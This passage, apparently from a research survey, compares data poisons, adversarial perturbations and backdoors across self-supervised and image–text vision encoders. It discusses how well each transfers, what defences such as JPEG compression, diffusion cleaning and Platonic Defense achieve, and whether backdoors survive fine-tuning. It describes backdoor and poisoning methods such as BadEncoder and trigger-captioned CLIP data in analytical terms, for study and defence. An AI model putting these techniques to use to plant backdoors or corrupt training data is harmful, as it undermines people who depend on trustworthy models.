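If each poison leaves some objective unharmed, an attacker can optimise for more than one. Ren and colleagues added a term to the contrastive loss that favours noise that is easy to sort by class. The term divides the spread of the noise within two classes by the distance between their averages, so it is small when the classes form tight, separate clusters. The combined noise, TUE, cut supervised accuracy on CIFAR-10 to 10.7% and SimCLR's to 52.4%. But they tested each version only against the view-matching method used to produce it. When Wang, Zhu and Gao trained other methods on the SimCLR version, MoCo still reached 71.2% and BYOL 79.5%.

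AUE and AAP are poisons made without a contrastive loss. AUE is error-minimising noise made under strong augmentation. AAP applies the same augmentations to adversarial noise, which pushes a trained classifier's prediction for each image towards a wrong class. On ImageNet-100, supervised learning and all four view-matching methods reached between 4.7% and 7.5% accuracy with AUE, compared with 61.8% to 77.8% on clean data. Poisoning CIFAR-10 with AUE took 2.7 hours on one graphics card, compared with 48 hours for the contrastive noise of He, Zha and Katabi.

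Liu, Backes and Zhang make their poison, TP, by alternating between a supervised loss and a contrastive one. They write the contrastive loss as two general aims of view matching, which are to keep views of the same picture together and to spread different pictures apart. Using the same network for both steps makes the poison much more effective. On CIFAR-10, the best victim model reached 41.7% accuracy with one shared network and 84.1% with two separate ones. Simply adding two half-strength poisons gave hardly any protection, with accuracy at 92.1%.

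Both groups tested all three poisons on CIFAR-100. The table gives the accuracy of whichever victim did best.

| Poison | Measured by Wang, Zhu and Gao | Measured by Liu, Backes and Zhang |
|---|---|---|
| AAP (targeted version) | 21.3% | 21.4% |
| AUE | 19.2% | 63.2% |
| TP | 27.0% | 16.5% |

The groups report similar results for AAP but very different results for AUE. Each group found its own poison the strongest. Wang, Zhu and Gao used a version of TP based on SimCLR's loss, which probably explains why the TP results differ. The disagreement over AUE has no such simple explanation. In Liu, Backes and Zhang's tests, AUE barely affected any of the view-matching methods. Until someone resolves this disagreement, anyone who chooses AUE to protect data based on the ImageNet-100 figures is taking a risk.

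### Captions, text and masked images

CLIP learns from captions instead of class labels, and captions vary much more. Liu, Jia and colleagues (2024), in *Multimodal Unlearnable Examples*, argue that the model therefore has no stable target to associate with noise added only to the image. Their method, MEM, also puts three or five optimised words in front of each caption, and the model learns to match the noise with those words. On Flickr30K, the median rank of the correct caption was 12 for a normally trained CLIP, 197 with error-minimising image noise, 412 with noise plus three words, and 711 for random guessing.

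Image noise alone worked better than the argument suggests. On MS-COCO, the largest of the three datasets, it moved the median rank from 5th to 1,213th, most of the way to MEM's 1,705th. Liu, Jia and colleagues attribute this to captions being closer together in a larger dataset. If so, the added words may matter less at web scale. That would be useful because the words are hard to hide. For example, one caption describing a bride begins "The baked instaa".

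Work from 2026 has moved to larger models, mainly to stop people from fine-tuning them on protected data. *The Pen is Mightier than the Pixel* (2026) suggests that vision-language models such as LLaVA may resist poisons designed for CLIP because they train for longer and have greater capacity. *To See is Not to Learn* (2026) also studies vision-language models, while *TextCloak* (2026) studies text used to fine-tune language models for instruction following and reasoning. Results from fine-tuning do not show whether unlearnable text would spoil next-token pretraining.

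Nobody appears to have tested an availability poison on MAE or another masked image model, but there is reason to expect the usual noise to have little effect. In view matching, the model only has to recognise two views as a pair, which it can do from the noise alone. In masked reconstruction, it has to predict the hidden parts of the picture. As with faint triggers, noise this weak hardly affects the squared error, so a model that predicted the noise perfectly but the content badly would still have a high loss. To create a shortcut, the noise in the visible squares would have to carry information about the content of the hidden ones. This may be possible, but it would require a new attack rather than an adaptation of the existing one. Next-token prediction should be hard to poison this way for a similar reason, since a model cannot predict all the other words from a few planted ones.

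The closest experiment tests for dataset ownership and uses no poison. *Dataset Ownership Verification in Contrastive Pre-trained Models* (2025) describes a statistical test that detects whether someone trained a contrastive encoder on a given dataset. The test failed to detect two MAE models that had trained on the dataset, with p-values of 0.75 and 0.44 against a threshold of 0.05. A trace that contrastive training leaves in an encoder may therefore be missing from a masked one, though this is not direct evidence about noise.

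### Protecting pictures from an unknown trainer

An attacker can be satisfied if a poison works on some victims. A protector cannot, because the person who scrapes the pictures chooses the objective afterwards and can try several. The protection is only as good as

$$\max_k\;\text{accuracy of the model trained with objective }k$$

and the lower this number, the better. By this measure, per-image noise made with SimCLR is nearly worthless on CIFAR-10. It holds SimCLR to 44.9%, but anyone who labels the images and trains a supervised model gets about 94%. Every failure of same-data transfer is a gap of this kind. The protector also can't repair the poison once the pictures are public, while the trainer can wait for a better method. If MAE does ignore the noise, then even the poisons that work on supervised learning and all four view-matching methods leave a large gap.

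The protector also doesn't know which classes a trainer will sort the pictures into. *Unlearnable Clusters* (2023) deals with this by grouping the pictures with CLIP's image encoder and giving each group its own noise.

The protector also has to poison nearly all of the data. *Beyond Full Poisoning* (2024) notes that existing availability attacks usually need to alter 100% of the training set, whereas a backdoor in a view-matching model needs about 0.5% to 1%. When AAP covers 95% of CIFAR-10 instead of all of it, supervised accuracy rises from 9.2% to 82.1%. Contrastive noise loses its effect more gradually as coverage falls. In the SimCLR experiments of He, Zha and Katabi, accuracy was 72.2% with per-image noise on 80% of the images and 83.7% with noise on half of them.

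For a single photographer these figures look discouraging, but they measure the wrong thing. She wants her pictures to be of no use, and need not ruin the whole model. A SimCLR encoder trained on the clean half alone reached 85.2%, slightly more than the 83.7% it reached with the poisoned half included. The poisoned pictures added nothing, so in that sense they were protected. A hospital that owns every slide in a collection can hope for more. (The watermarks that Dai and colleagues evaluated are for owners who would rather prove misuse than prevent it.)

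### Countermeasures and their cost

Compressing the images is the defence that needs the least computation. Wang, Zhu and Gao tried JPEG compression against five poisons, and it raised supervised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 9–30% to 82–85%. That is still more than ten points below the 95.5% that clean data gives. Converting the images to greyscale hardly helped, as expected, since the noise mostly came from training with greyscale augmentation. No simple filter works on every poison. *Unlearnable Examples Give a False Sense of Security* (2023) reports that JPEG fails against error-minimising noise and that greyscale fails against noise made of coloured patches.

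Adversarial training makes a model give the same answer despite any small change to an image, including the poison. It restored SimCLR's accuracy to between 77.5% and 80.9% in the same five tests, but it made training much longer and reduced accuracy on clean images. He, Zha and Katabi did better against their own noise by deleting a random quarter of the pixels and filling them in from the rest. SimCLR then reached 85.6% with per-image noise and 88.2% with per-class noise.

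A trainer can also clean the images with a diffusion model, which adds noise and then removes it along with the poison. *The Devil's Advocate* (2023) reports that this works better than adversarial training. In Wang, Zhu and Gao's tests, SimCLR reached 80% to 83% accuracy on images cleaned this way. The method needs a suitable diffusion model, and therefore a good deal of other data and computing, which a large company has but a small one may not.

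Starting from a model that someone else pretrained on clean data is the most awkward defence for protectors, because most trainers do it anyway. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *When Priors Backfire*, fine-tuned an ImageNet classifier on poisoned CIFAR-10. With TUE, the poison that Ren and colleagues designed for both supervised and contrastive training, the classifier still reached 82.7% accuracy, compared with 84.1% when fine-tuned on clean data and 10.7% for a model trained from scratch on the poisoned data. The pretrained network already has features for the images' content and can link them to the labels without using the noise. Wang, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *Channel-Level Semantic Perturbations*, trace much of the effect to the early layers. Under one poison, a pretrained network reached 79.3% accuracy when they froze its first half, but only 12.4% when they froze its second half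 instead.

Whether a multimodal poison works can also depend on the model's starting weights. Liu, Jia and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's CLIP models on protected photographs of 200 celebrities with invented names. With a ResNet-50 image encoder, the right match appeared among the first ten results 6.7% of the time, down from 80.7% without protection. With a vision transformer, it appeared 93.3% of the time, down from 94.0%. The architecture alone doesn't explain this, because the same type of transformer did badly when the researchers trained it from scratch on poisoned data.

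Protectors can respond in turn with BAIT, a poison that Li, Xu and colleagues designed against a pretrained stand-in model. Its noise pulls each image towards a wrong label strongly enough to override what the network has already learned. BAIT held the fine-tuned ImageNet classifier to 14.4% accuracy and withstood all but the heaviest JPEG compression. At the heaviest setting accuracy rose to 68.1%, but even clean images compressed that far gave only 74.0%. The tests used supervised classifiers, so a trainer who switched to SimCLR or MAE might still get round BAIT.

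## Adversarial inputs and the similarity of encoders

In an adversarial attack, the attacker changes only the picture he submits to a trained encoder, so he doesn't need to poison its training data. He can compute a harmful change directly if the encoder's weights are public. Otherwise, he can compute the change on a public encoder and try it on the private one. *X-Transfer Attacks* (2025) points out that this takes fewer resources and is less conspicuous than sending the private model many queries. However, it works only if the two encoders share a weakness.

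### Moving a representation without labels

Someone attacking an ordinary classifier looks for a small change that raises its loss on the correct label. A pretrained encoder outputs no labels, so the attacker uses its vector for the clean picture as the reference point. For an encoder $f$, a picture $x$ and a limit $\epsilon$ on the change to any colour value, he solves

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\; d\big(f(x+\delta),\,f(x)\big)$$

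where $d$ is a distance such as one minus the cosine similarity. To steer the picture towards a particular class, he can instead minimise the distance to $f(x')$, where $x'$ is a picture of that class. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) uses a picture as an anchor in this way and reports success against encoders trained with ten self-supervised methods.

Moving a picture's features a large distance doesn't guarantee a wrong prediction. A linear classifier chooses between "dog" and "cat" by the sign of $(w_{\text{dog}}-w_{\text{cat}})^\top f(x)$, so movement at right angles to $w_{\text{dog}}-w_{\text{cat}}$ doesn't affect the choice. The attacker doesn't know these weights, because someone else will train the classifier later. Zhou, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples*, make the same point about SimCLR, where a strongly perturbed picture may stay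 within its own class. Their attack, AdvEncoder, therefore also changes the picture's fine texture, on the theory that networks use texture to tell classes apart.

AdvEncoder produces universal perturbations. A universal perturbation is a single $\delta$ that the attacker adds to every picture:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\epsilon}\;\mathbb E_x\; d\big(f(x+\delta),\,f(x)\big)$$

A universal adversarial perturbation must disturb the encoder on nearly all images, so it can't depend on the peculiarities of any one of them. The attacker computes it once and can reuse it on unseen images.

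### What makes a perturbation carry over

In input transfer, the attacker computes a perturbation on a source encoder $f_s$ and uses it on a target encoder $f_t$. For a small $\delta$, each encoder responds roughly linearly,

$$f(x+\delta)\approx f(x)+J(x)\,\delta$$

where the matrix $J(x)$ holds the sensitivity of every output to every colour value. The attacker chooses $\delta$ to suit $J_s$, but the target moves by $J_t\delta$.

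An attack made on the source encoder can still affect the target when the two encoders' sensitivities only partly agree. Suppose that each of the 150,528 colour values in a 224 × 224 image affects one output of each encoder equally strongly, either raising or lowering it. The best attack on the source changes every value by $\epsilon$ in the direction that raises the source's output. If the target's sensitivities have the same sign as the source's for 60% of the values, then 60% of the changes raise the target's output and 40% lower it, so it moves 20% as far as it would under an attack made for the target. If the signs agree for only 50% of the values, as expected by chance, the target's output would typically move about 0.3% as far, the same as under random noise.

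Two encoders may share sensitivities because they have the same objective, the same architecture, similar training data or similar scale. As with poisoning, an experiment can isolate the effect of the objective only if it changes nothing else. Testing a perturbation on the encoder it was made for measures how vulnerable that encoder is, but not whether another encoder has the same weaknesses, since two equally vulnerable encoders may have quite different ones.

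### Perturbing SimCLR, MAE and CLIP

Ban and Dong (2022), in *Pre-trained Adversarial Perturbations*, made a universal perturbation for each of several public encoders. Fine-tuning changes an encoder's early layers least, so their method strengthens the activations in those layers until they drown out useful features. They fine-tuned each encoder on ten classification datasets and added the perturbation to the test images. The table gives the average error rate for the strongest version of their method and for an older attack that computes the perturbation from singular vectors.

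| Encoder | Network | Ban and Dong's attack | Older attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | ResNet-50 | 77.8% | 58.2% |
| SimCLR | ResNet-101 | 72.2% | 46.6% |
| MoCo | ResNet-50 | 59.7% | 43.8% |
| CLIP | ResNet-50 | 93.6% | 88.8% |
| MAE | Vision transformer | 95.3% | 22.6% |

These rates include mistakes that the models would make anyway. For SimCLR and MAE, brightening the pictures by the same amount gave error rates of 12.5% to 13.8%, so the perturbation's pattern accounts for most of the errors.

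MAE looks more vulnerable than SimCLR under Ban and Dong's attack but much less vulnerable under the older attack, so neither column supports a general ranking of the objectives. MAE also used a different network, and the choice of network can matter a great deal on a single task. On STL-10, the error rate was 90.1% for the larger SimCLR network and 45.1% for the smaller one. MoCo and SimCLR are easier to compare because both used a ResNet-50 and ImageNet, and the 18-point gap between them suggests that their training recipes matter. CLIP was trained on far more data, with captions. Its average also includes a doubtful CIFAR-100 entry, since eight of the eleven attacks on CLIP have the same error rate on that dataset, 80.41%.

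Ban and Dong ran each experiment once and reported the best of four checkpoints, so small differences mean little. More importantly, they tested each perturbation only on fine-tuned copies of the encoder it was made for. These copies start from that encoder's weights, so the results show that perturbations persist through fine-tuning, not that they transfer between pretraining objectives.

### Fourteen methods on one network

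Zhou, Hu and colleagues controlled for architecture by attacking fourteen kinds of encoder that all used a ResNet-18. One set of encoders was pretrained on CIFAR-10 and the other on ImageNet. The table gives AdvEncoder's average success rate for five of the pretraining methods, over eight combinations of attacker's data and downstream task. SupCon is a version of SimCLR's loss that uses labels to decide which pictures belong together.

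| Method | Pretrained on CIFAR-10 | Pretrained on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 66.7% | 73.3% |
| MoCo v2+ | 61.0% | 72.6% |
| BYOL | 84.3% | 76.1% |
| DINO | 82.0% | 73.1% |
| SupCon | 88.4% | 66.9% |

Zhou and colleagues conclude that MoCo and SimCLR are relatively robust and that BYOL, SupCon and NNCLR are relatively weak. This matches the results for encoders pretrained on CIFAR-10, where SupCon was the most vulnerable of the fourteen methods. When the encoders were pretrained on ImageNet instead, SupCon was the least vulnerable, and the gap between BYOL and SimCLR shrank from about 18 points to 3. The pretraining data, or something that changed with it, affected the ranking as much as the objective did.

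They also tried a visible patch covering 3% of the picture. On the ImageNet encoders, its average success rate was above 91% for every method, too close to the ceiling to allow a comparison of objectives. A patch that sends every picture to the same class changes 90% of predictions in a balanced ten-class task and 99% in a hundred-class task. With CIFAR-10 as both the attacker's data and the downstream task, the rates for the fourteen methods were 88% to 92%, and with a 100-class ImageNet task they were 98% to 99%, so the patch seems to have affected all the encoders in the same way.

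Zhou and colleagues tested input transfer directly, with traffic-sign recognition as the downstream task. They found that their perturbations transfer between self-supervised methods and between pretraining datasets. However, all the encoders used the same small convolutional network, and none was pretrained with masked reconstruction or captions.

### One kind of objective, different training pictures

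Pretraining data also matters within the JEPA family. JEPA predicts vectors instead of pixels, so one might expect it to be less sensitive to noise. *Cracks in Embeddings* (Mansur, Yadav and Mishra, 2026) tested four JEPA-type encoders on chest X-rays. CheXWorld, X-WIN and RadJEPA were pretrained on medical images, and I-JEPA on ImageNet.

The researchers froze the encoders and trained a small predictor and classifier on 78,468 X-rays to recognise 14 findings. They then distorted the test images and ran two black-box attacks, which use only a model's outputs. SPSA tries random changes and follows those that move the representation furthest. The Boundary Attack starts with a large change that alters the prediction, then gradually reduces the size of that change. The table shows AUROC at the highest setting of each test. An AUROC of 0.5 is equivalent to guessing, and 1 is perfect ranking.

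| Test | CheXWorld | X-WIN | RadJEPA | I-JEPA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean images | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| SPSA | 0.58 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.60 |
| Boundary Attack | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.53 |
| Random noise | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.54 |
| Brightness | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.53 | 0.63 |
| Contrast | 0.47 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.62 |

Noise and the two attacks mainly harmed I-JEPA, while changes in brightness and contrast did more harm to the medical encoders. Four models with a similar objective can therefore fail in opposite ways. Their different training images may explain this, but the models also form their prediction tasks differently, and Mansur and colleagues had to retrain X-WIN on a smaller dataset because its original weights were not public.

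The scores for clean images are so low that they cannot fall much, partly because of the readout. A plain linear classifier on I-JEPA's vectors reached 0.75 on clean images, well above the 0.65 in the table. When Mansur and colleagues retrained the predictor on clean and distorted images together, I-JEPA averaged 0.68 on distorted images. This is higher than the original predictor's score on clean images, so some of the gain probably comes from a better readout rather than from robustness.

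The attacks may also have been weak. The Boundary Attack was limited to 80 queries per image, which may be why it failed against three encoders. Mansur and colleagues report that the "mildest" brightness change disturbed the representations of CheXWorld and X-WIN most. This is because that setting multiplies every pixel by 0.3, which darkens the image severely.

The study doesn't compare JEPA with SimCLR, MAE or CLIP encoders, so it can't show whether JEPA is more or less robust than other objectives. It also doesn't test whether adversarial inputs transfer between encoders, because both attacks query the model they target.

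### From a source to a target

*One Perturbation is Enough* (2024) gives the most detailed source–target results. It tests universal perturbations on four models that link images and text. Two are CLIP models, one with a vision transformer and one with a convolutional network. The other two, TCL and X-VLM, add other losses to image–text matching. Each cell gives the attack's success rates for both directions of search between captions and images, judged on the first ten results.

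| Made on | Tested on TCL | Tested on X-VLM | Tested on CLIP, transformer | Tested on CLIP, convolutional |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TCL | 94%, 89% | 15%, 23% | 44%, 58% | 50%, 64% |
| X-VLM | 23%, 40% | 95%, 89% | 40%, 54% | 52%, 63% |
| CLIP, transformer | 17%, 26% | 14%, 25% | 96%, 95% | 64%, 73% |
| CLIP, convolutional | 13%, 28% | 12%, 28% | 41%, 52% | 88%, 87% |

Although the two CLIP models have the same objective and training data, attacks do not consistently transfer better between them than from other models. The CLIP transformer is the best source of attacks on the convolutional CLIP, but the convolutional CLIP is no better a source than TCL or X-VLM for attacks on the CLIP transformer. Both CLIP models are also easier to fool than TCL and X-VLM, whichever source the attacker uses. A high transfer rate may therefore reflect a fragile target more than a close match between the source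 and target encoders.

Transfer also depends on the attack method. With an older method, ETU, perturbations made on the CLIP transformer succeeded 68% and 71% of the time on the convolutional CLIP, while those made on TCL and X-VLM succeeded only 25% to 32% of the time. A shared objective and dataset seemed to matter much more under ETU than under the newer attack, which may be better at finding weaknesses that many models share. *X-Transfer Attacks* has the same goal and presents universal perturbations for CLIP models that carry over to new data, models and tasks.

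Even a shared type of objective doesn't guarantee transfer. CLIP and ALIGN, Google's image–text model, both train with a contrastive loss, but *Proxy Robustness in Vision Language Models is Effortlessly Transferable* (2026) finds that ALIGN partly withstands adversarial images made against CLIP. The two models differ in architecture and training data, and either difference could explain this.

*Backbone is All You Need* (2026) compares detectors of AI-generated images built on three frozen encoders: CLIP, DINOv2 (trained without captions) and Swin (another kind of vision transformer). Perturbations transferred between CLIP and Swin about 56% of the time. Those made on CLIP or Swin succeeded on DINOv2 only 8% to 10% of the time, but those made on DINOv2 succeeded 31% of the time on CLIP and 28% on Swin.

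The paper attributes DINOv2's resistance to its architecture, in particular its register tokens, which are extra inputs that reduce stray peaks in its internal vectors. But DINOv2's training objective and data also differ from CLIP's, so this experiment can't show which difference caused the resistance. The attack may also have weakened the detector on DINOv2 more than readers would infer from the 8% to 10% figure. Its AUROC after the attack was only about 0.60 to 0.65, which means it ranked a random generated image above a random real one about 60% to 65% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

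Similar groupings appear when the encoders supply images to a language model. *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) put several robust encoders into LLaVA, a model that answers questions about pictures. Adversarial images transferred well among the CLIP-based encoders and between two encoders from the AdvXL family, but not between the two groups. Sharing the same language model made little difference to transfer. Some of the transfer within the CLIP group may occur because robust encoders such as Sim-CLIP start with CLIP's weights.

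No published study appears to have compared how adversarial perturbations transfer among MAE, view-matching and image–text encoders under matched conditions. Such a test needs no new pretraining, because vision transformers of the same size, trained on ImageNet, are already available for MAE, DINO and MoCo v3. An experimenter could make perturbations on each model and test them on the others. The architecture and training data would be the same, though augmentation and training length would still differ.

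### Do large encoders converge?

The Platonic Representation Hypothesis gives a theoretical reason to expect more transfer as models improve. It holds that capable models converge on a similar way of representing the world, whatever their architecture, objective or type of data. On this view, CLIP and DINOv2 come to represent the same pictures as similar because both learn about the same world.

A simple way to compare two encoders is to check whether they place the same pictures near a given picture. Their vectors can't be compared number by number, since the encoders may have different dimensions and arrange them differently. Agreement is the fraction of the picture's ten nearest neighbours that the two encoders share, so four shared pictures give 0.4. In a collection of 10,000 pictures, two unrelated encoders would average about 0.001.

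Centred kernel nearest-neighbour alignment, or CKNNA, refines this count by also comparing how similar the shared neighbours are. Let $s_{ij}$ be the inner product of encoder $f$'s vectors for pictures $i$ and $j$, minus the average for picture $i$, and let $t_{ij}$ be the same quantity for encoder $g$. Let $\alpha_{ij}$ be 1 if $j$ is among the $k$ nearest neighbours of $i$ in both encoders, and 0 otherwise. Then

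$$A(f,g)=\sum_{i\neq j}\alpha_{ij}\,s_{ij}\,t_{ij},\qquad \text{CKNNA}(f,g)=\frac{A(f,g)}{\sqrt{A(f,f)\,A(g,g)}}$$

An encoder compared with itself scores 1. Chen, Dong and colleagues proposed Platonic Defense, which checks a suspect encoder against trusted ones. Using this measure with ten neighbours on ImageNet, they found substantial agreement among models that included DINOv2, CLIP and a vision-language model. Untrained networks with the same architectures scored below 0.01, so the agreement must come from training.

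Such agreement should help adversarial inputs transfer, but researchers measure CKNNA on ordinary photographs, a weakness it shares with the linear maps between JEPA encoders. In the linear approximation, agreement on photographs constrains $J_s$ and $J_t$ only in the directions in which photographs vary, and an adversarial perturbation usually points in other directions.

The results for DINOv2 also show that similarity can't fully explain transfer. CKNNA gives the same score whichever encoder comes first, but perturbations transferred from DINOv2 to CLIP about three times as often as in the other direction. Convergence may still raise transfer rates on average. To test this, researchers would have to measure CKNNA and transfer on the same pairs of encoders, preferably at several model sizes.

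### Disagreement as a sign of a backdoor

Convergence has the opposite effect on backdoors, making them easier to detect. A trigger works only on an encoder that has learned it, so the more similarly encoders represent clean images, the more a difference in how they represent a triggered image stands out.

Chen, Dong and colleagues use this signal by training a network to measure how well a suspect encoder's vector $z^s$ fits the vectors $z^r$ that trusted reference encoders give to the same picture. Their standard references are DINOv2 and the image encoder of SigLIP2. The network learns to give a low score, called the energy, to vectors from the same picture and a high score to vectors from different pictures. A second network repairs suspicious vectors by moving them towards values that fit the references. Neither network needs examples of the attack.

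The method has a theoretical guarantee. The ideal energy is $E^*=-\log p(z^s\mid z^r)$, apart from a term that depends only on the references and cancels out. For matched vectors, its average is the entropy $H(Z^s\mid Z^r)$, or how uncertain $z^s$ remains once the references are known. For mismatched vectors, the average is at least $H(Z^s)$. The gap is therefore at least

$$H(Z^s)-H(Z^s\mid Z^r)=I(Z^s;Z^r)$$

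which is the mutual information, or how much the references reveal about the suspect encoder's vector. Encoders that share more information give a wider gap.

This guarantee covers vectors from randomly mismatched pictures, but not an attacker who chooses where to move a picture's vector. An adversarial input that shifts a picture from one breed of dog to a similar breed may still fit the references fairly well, whereas a backdoor usually sends many kinds of pictures to one class.

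The experimental results follow this pattern. Chen, Dong and colleagues tested seven backdoors in a DINO encoder and two in CLIP, along with five adversarial attacks designed to cause any wrong answer. The table gives averages with the defence in place.

| Attack | Accuracy on clean pictures | Accuracy on attacked pictures | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoors in DINO | 77.5% | 66.5% | 3.4% |
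| Backdoors in CLIP | 64.0% | 54.8% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial inputs | 78.6% | 63.7% | 36.3% |

Without the defence, the DINO backdoors succeeded 99.2% of the time and the adversarial inputs 99.6%. With it, adversarial inputs still succeeded 36.3% of the time, but this figure understates the defence because it counts every wrong answer as a success for the attacker. The defended model misclassifies 21.4% of clean pictures, so the attacks add about 15 points. Detection is less convincing than repair. The energy separated backdoored from clean pictures with an average AUROC of 0.94, compared with 0.76 for adversarial inputs and 0.53 for the hardest of the five attacks.

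The repair results are also indirect evidence about whether adversarial inputs transfer between encoders. The reference encoders receive the same perturbed image as the attacked encoder, and they can help repair its vector only if the perturbation hasn't disrupted their own outputs too. These perturbations evidently didn't transfer completely. But the attacks weren't designed to transfer, and an attacker who knows which references a defender uses could search for one perturbation that works against all of them.

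Chen, Dong and colleagues assume an attacker who controls the whole pretraining process, so the DINO results shouldn't be read as evidence about data poisoning. The seven attacks succeeded 99.2% of the time on average, so each must have succeeded more than 94% of the time. That includes the patch from Saha and colleagues, which did far less well when they only poisoned the data.

Noisy Alignment was the hardest of the seven backdoors to remove. It still succeeded 18.2% of the time after repair, though training the detection and repair networks together reduced this to 4.2%. The defence also depends heavily on one reference, SigLIP2. In an experiment with four references, the researchers let the backdoor affect some of them as well as the suspect encoder. The attack's success rate was zero when they corrupted any one of the other three references, but 25.7% when they corrupted SigLIP2 alone.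 With SigLIP2 and one other corrupted, it was between 46.2% and 78.2%, and with all four it was 100%.

A user with trusted copies of DINOv2 and SigLIP2 could discard the suspect encoder and classify pictures with those models instead. The defence is more useful when the suspect encoder can do something the references can't, such as interpret tissue slides. In that case, though, the references provide less information about its vectors, and the energy gap the method relies on may be narrower.

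## What fine-tuning and other downstream uses do to an attack

A backdoor can work under one readout (zero-shot matching, a linear classifier or full fine-tuning) and fail under another. Testing two pretraining objectives with different readouts can therefore create an apparent difference between them, and an unsuitable readout can hide a real one.

### One triggered picture under three readouts

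Suppose an encoder represents each picture as three numbers. The first measures how much the picture looks like a dog, and the second how much it looks like a banana. The third is a feature that is zero for ordinary pictures of dogs and bananas. A clean picture of a dog has the vector (1, 0, 0), and a clean picture of a banana has (0, 1, 0). After an attacker poisons the pretraining captions, a picture of a dog with the trigger has the vector (0.6, 0, 0.8).

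In zero-shot matching, the classifier compares this vector with the vectors of two phrases. Let "a photo of a dog" be (1, 0, 0) and "a photo of a banana" be (0, 0.6, 0.8). The banana phrase's vector can be some distance from those of the banana pictures because CLIP's loss only requires each picture to match its own caption better than the others. Clean pictures still match the right phrase. The triggered dog scores 0.6 with the dog phrase and 0.64 with the banana phrase, so the classifier labels it a banana.

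A linear classifier learns a weight for each feature from clean pictures. The gradient for a weight is proportional to the feature it multiplies, and the third feature is zero on clean pictures, so if the weights start at zero, the third weight stays at zero. The classifier therefore compares only the dog and banana features, which are 0.6 and 0 for the triggered picture, and classifies it as a dog. The backdoor seems to have gone, although the encoder is the same. A backdoor can also affect the linear classifier but not zero-shot matching. Zero-shot matching classifies a triggered dog at (0.5, 0.7, −0.5) as a dog, but the linear classifier ignores the third feature and classifies it as a banana.

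Full fine-tuning also changes the encoder. The new training pictures don't contain the trigger, so training doesn't directly correct its effect, but changes that help with the new task can disturb it. A backdoor that works through the third feature is at risk because the task doesn't need that feature, while one that works through the banana feature is safer if the new task includes bananas. Real encoders have hundreds of overlapping features, but the example suggests that a backdoor should survive a change of readout better if it relies on features that clean pictures of the target class also activate.

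### Zero-shot matching and linear classifiers

Carlini and Terzis used their poisoned CLIP models to compare zero-shot matching with a linear classifier trained on 50,000 randomly chosen ImageNet images. With targeted poisoning, the linear classifier was vulnerable exactly when zero-shot matching was. With backdoors, however, zero-shot matching could be vulnerable when the linear classifier was not, and they did not explain why.

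The third feature in the example offers one explanation. CLIP's loss pulls triggered pictures towards text about the target class but never compares pictures with each other, so the triggered pictures don't necessarily end up among real pictures of that class. *CleanCLIP* (Bansal, Singhi and colleagues, 2023) found that triggered pictures in a poisoned CLIP model formed their own cluster, far from their clean originals. This fits the explanation but doesn't confirm it, because the paper didn't report how far the cluster was from pictures of the target class. The explanation also doesn't account for targeted poisoning, where captions pull the photograph towards text in the same way but the two readouts agreed.

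An attacker who controls the model can make an attack work under both zero-shot matching and trained classifiers. *BadEncoder* (Jia, Liu and Gong, 2021) altered the weights of CLIP's image encoder and reported high success under both. Its training loss pulls the embeddings of triggered pictures directly towards those of real pictures of the target class, whereas ordinary CLIP training on poisoned captions does not.

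### How much fine-tuning removes

CTRL, the frequency-pattern attack, poisons only the data. Li and colleagues tested it on SimCLR encoders, both with a small classifier on the frozen encoder and with full fine-tuning. The table gives success rates on CIFAR-10 at two trigger strengths, where 50 is the strength used in the poisoned training images.

| Trigger strength at test time | Frozen encoder | Full fine-tuning |
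|---|---|---|
| 50 | 67.3% | 65.1% |
| 100 | 86.3% | 71.7% |

Fine-tuning lowered the success rate by 2 points with the weaker trigger and by about 15 with the stronger one. By the reasoning above, CTRL should survive fine-tuning fairly well because it puts triggered pictures among real pictures of the target class. The test also favored the attacker, since the encoder was pretrained and fine-tuned on the same dataset. Even so, the larger drop occurred with the objective and poison unchanged, and it is at least as large as some published gaps between objectives.

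Fine-tuning had a larger effect on the poisoned CLIP models of Bansal and colleagues. They poisoned 1,500 of 3 million image-text pairs with "banana" as the target, and zero-shot matching then assigned about 99% of triggered pictures to that class. They measured how far the trigger moves a picture's vector by calculating $2-2\cos$ between the vectors of the picture and its triggered copy. The average was 0.4 in a clean model, 1.62 in the poisoned one, and 0.71 after they fine-tuned the poisoned encoder on clean labelled pictures. Bansal and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning erases the backdoor, although the trigger still moved the vectors further than it did in the clean model.

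These two results are at most weak evidence that backdoors survive better in SimCLR than in CLIP, because the studies used different triggers, datasets and amounts of fine-tuning, and one measured success rates while the other measured distances.

There is better evidence that the pretraining objective affects how long a backdoor lasts. Bansal and colleagues also developed a way to clean a poisoned CLIP model without labels. They fine-tune it on 100,000 clean pairs with CLIP's loss plus a contrastive loss that matches each picture, and each text, with an augmented copy of itself. In *Effective Backdoor Mitigation in Vision-Language Models Depends on the Pre-training Objective*, Verma, Bhatt and colleagues (2023) tried this on models they had pretrained on 3 million or 6 million pairs with several objectives. It worked on models pretrained with CLIP's loss alone but failed, even after extensive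 tuning, on those whose pretraining had also included a self-supervised loss. Perhaps those models had learned the backdoor while minimizing both losses, so further training on the same losses did little to remove it.

The added loss made some backdoors slightly weaker before cleaning. In Bansal and colleagues' experiments, it lowered the attack's success rate from 99.9% to 90.7% with a patch and from 99.2% to 88.4% with a slight warping of the picture, but hardly changed it with a blended pattern. A developer might therefore prefer the combined loss after testing the models straight after pretraining, but CLIP's loss alone after testing them once cleaned.

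### Comparing a fine-tuned MAE with a frozen BYOL

Saha and colleagues' patch succeeded on 29.1% of pictures with BYOL and 1.7% with MAE, but they froze the BYOL encoder and fine-tuned the MAE. If $S$ is the success rate for a given objective and readout, the difference between the two results has two parts:

$$
\begin{aligned}
S(\text{BYOL, linear})-S(\text{MAE, fine-tuned})={}&\big[S(\text{BYOL, linear})-S(\text{MAE, linear})\big]\\
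&+\big[S(\text{MAE, linear})-S(\text{MAE, fine-tuned})\big]
\end{aligned}
$$

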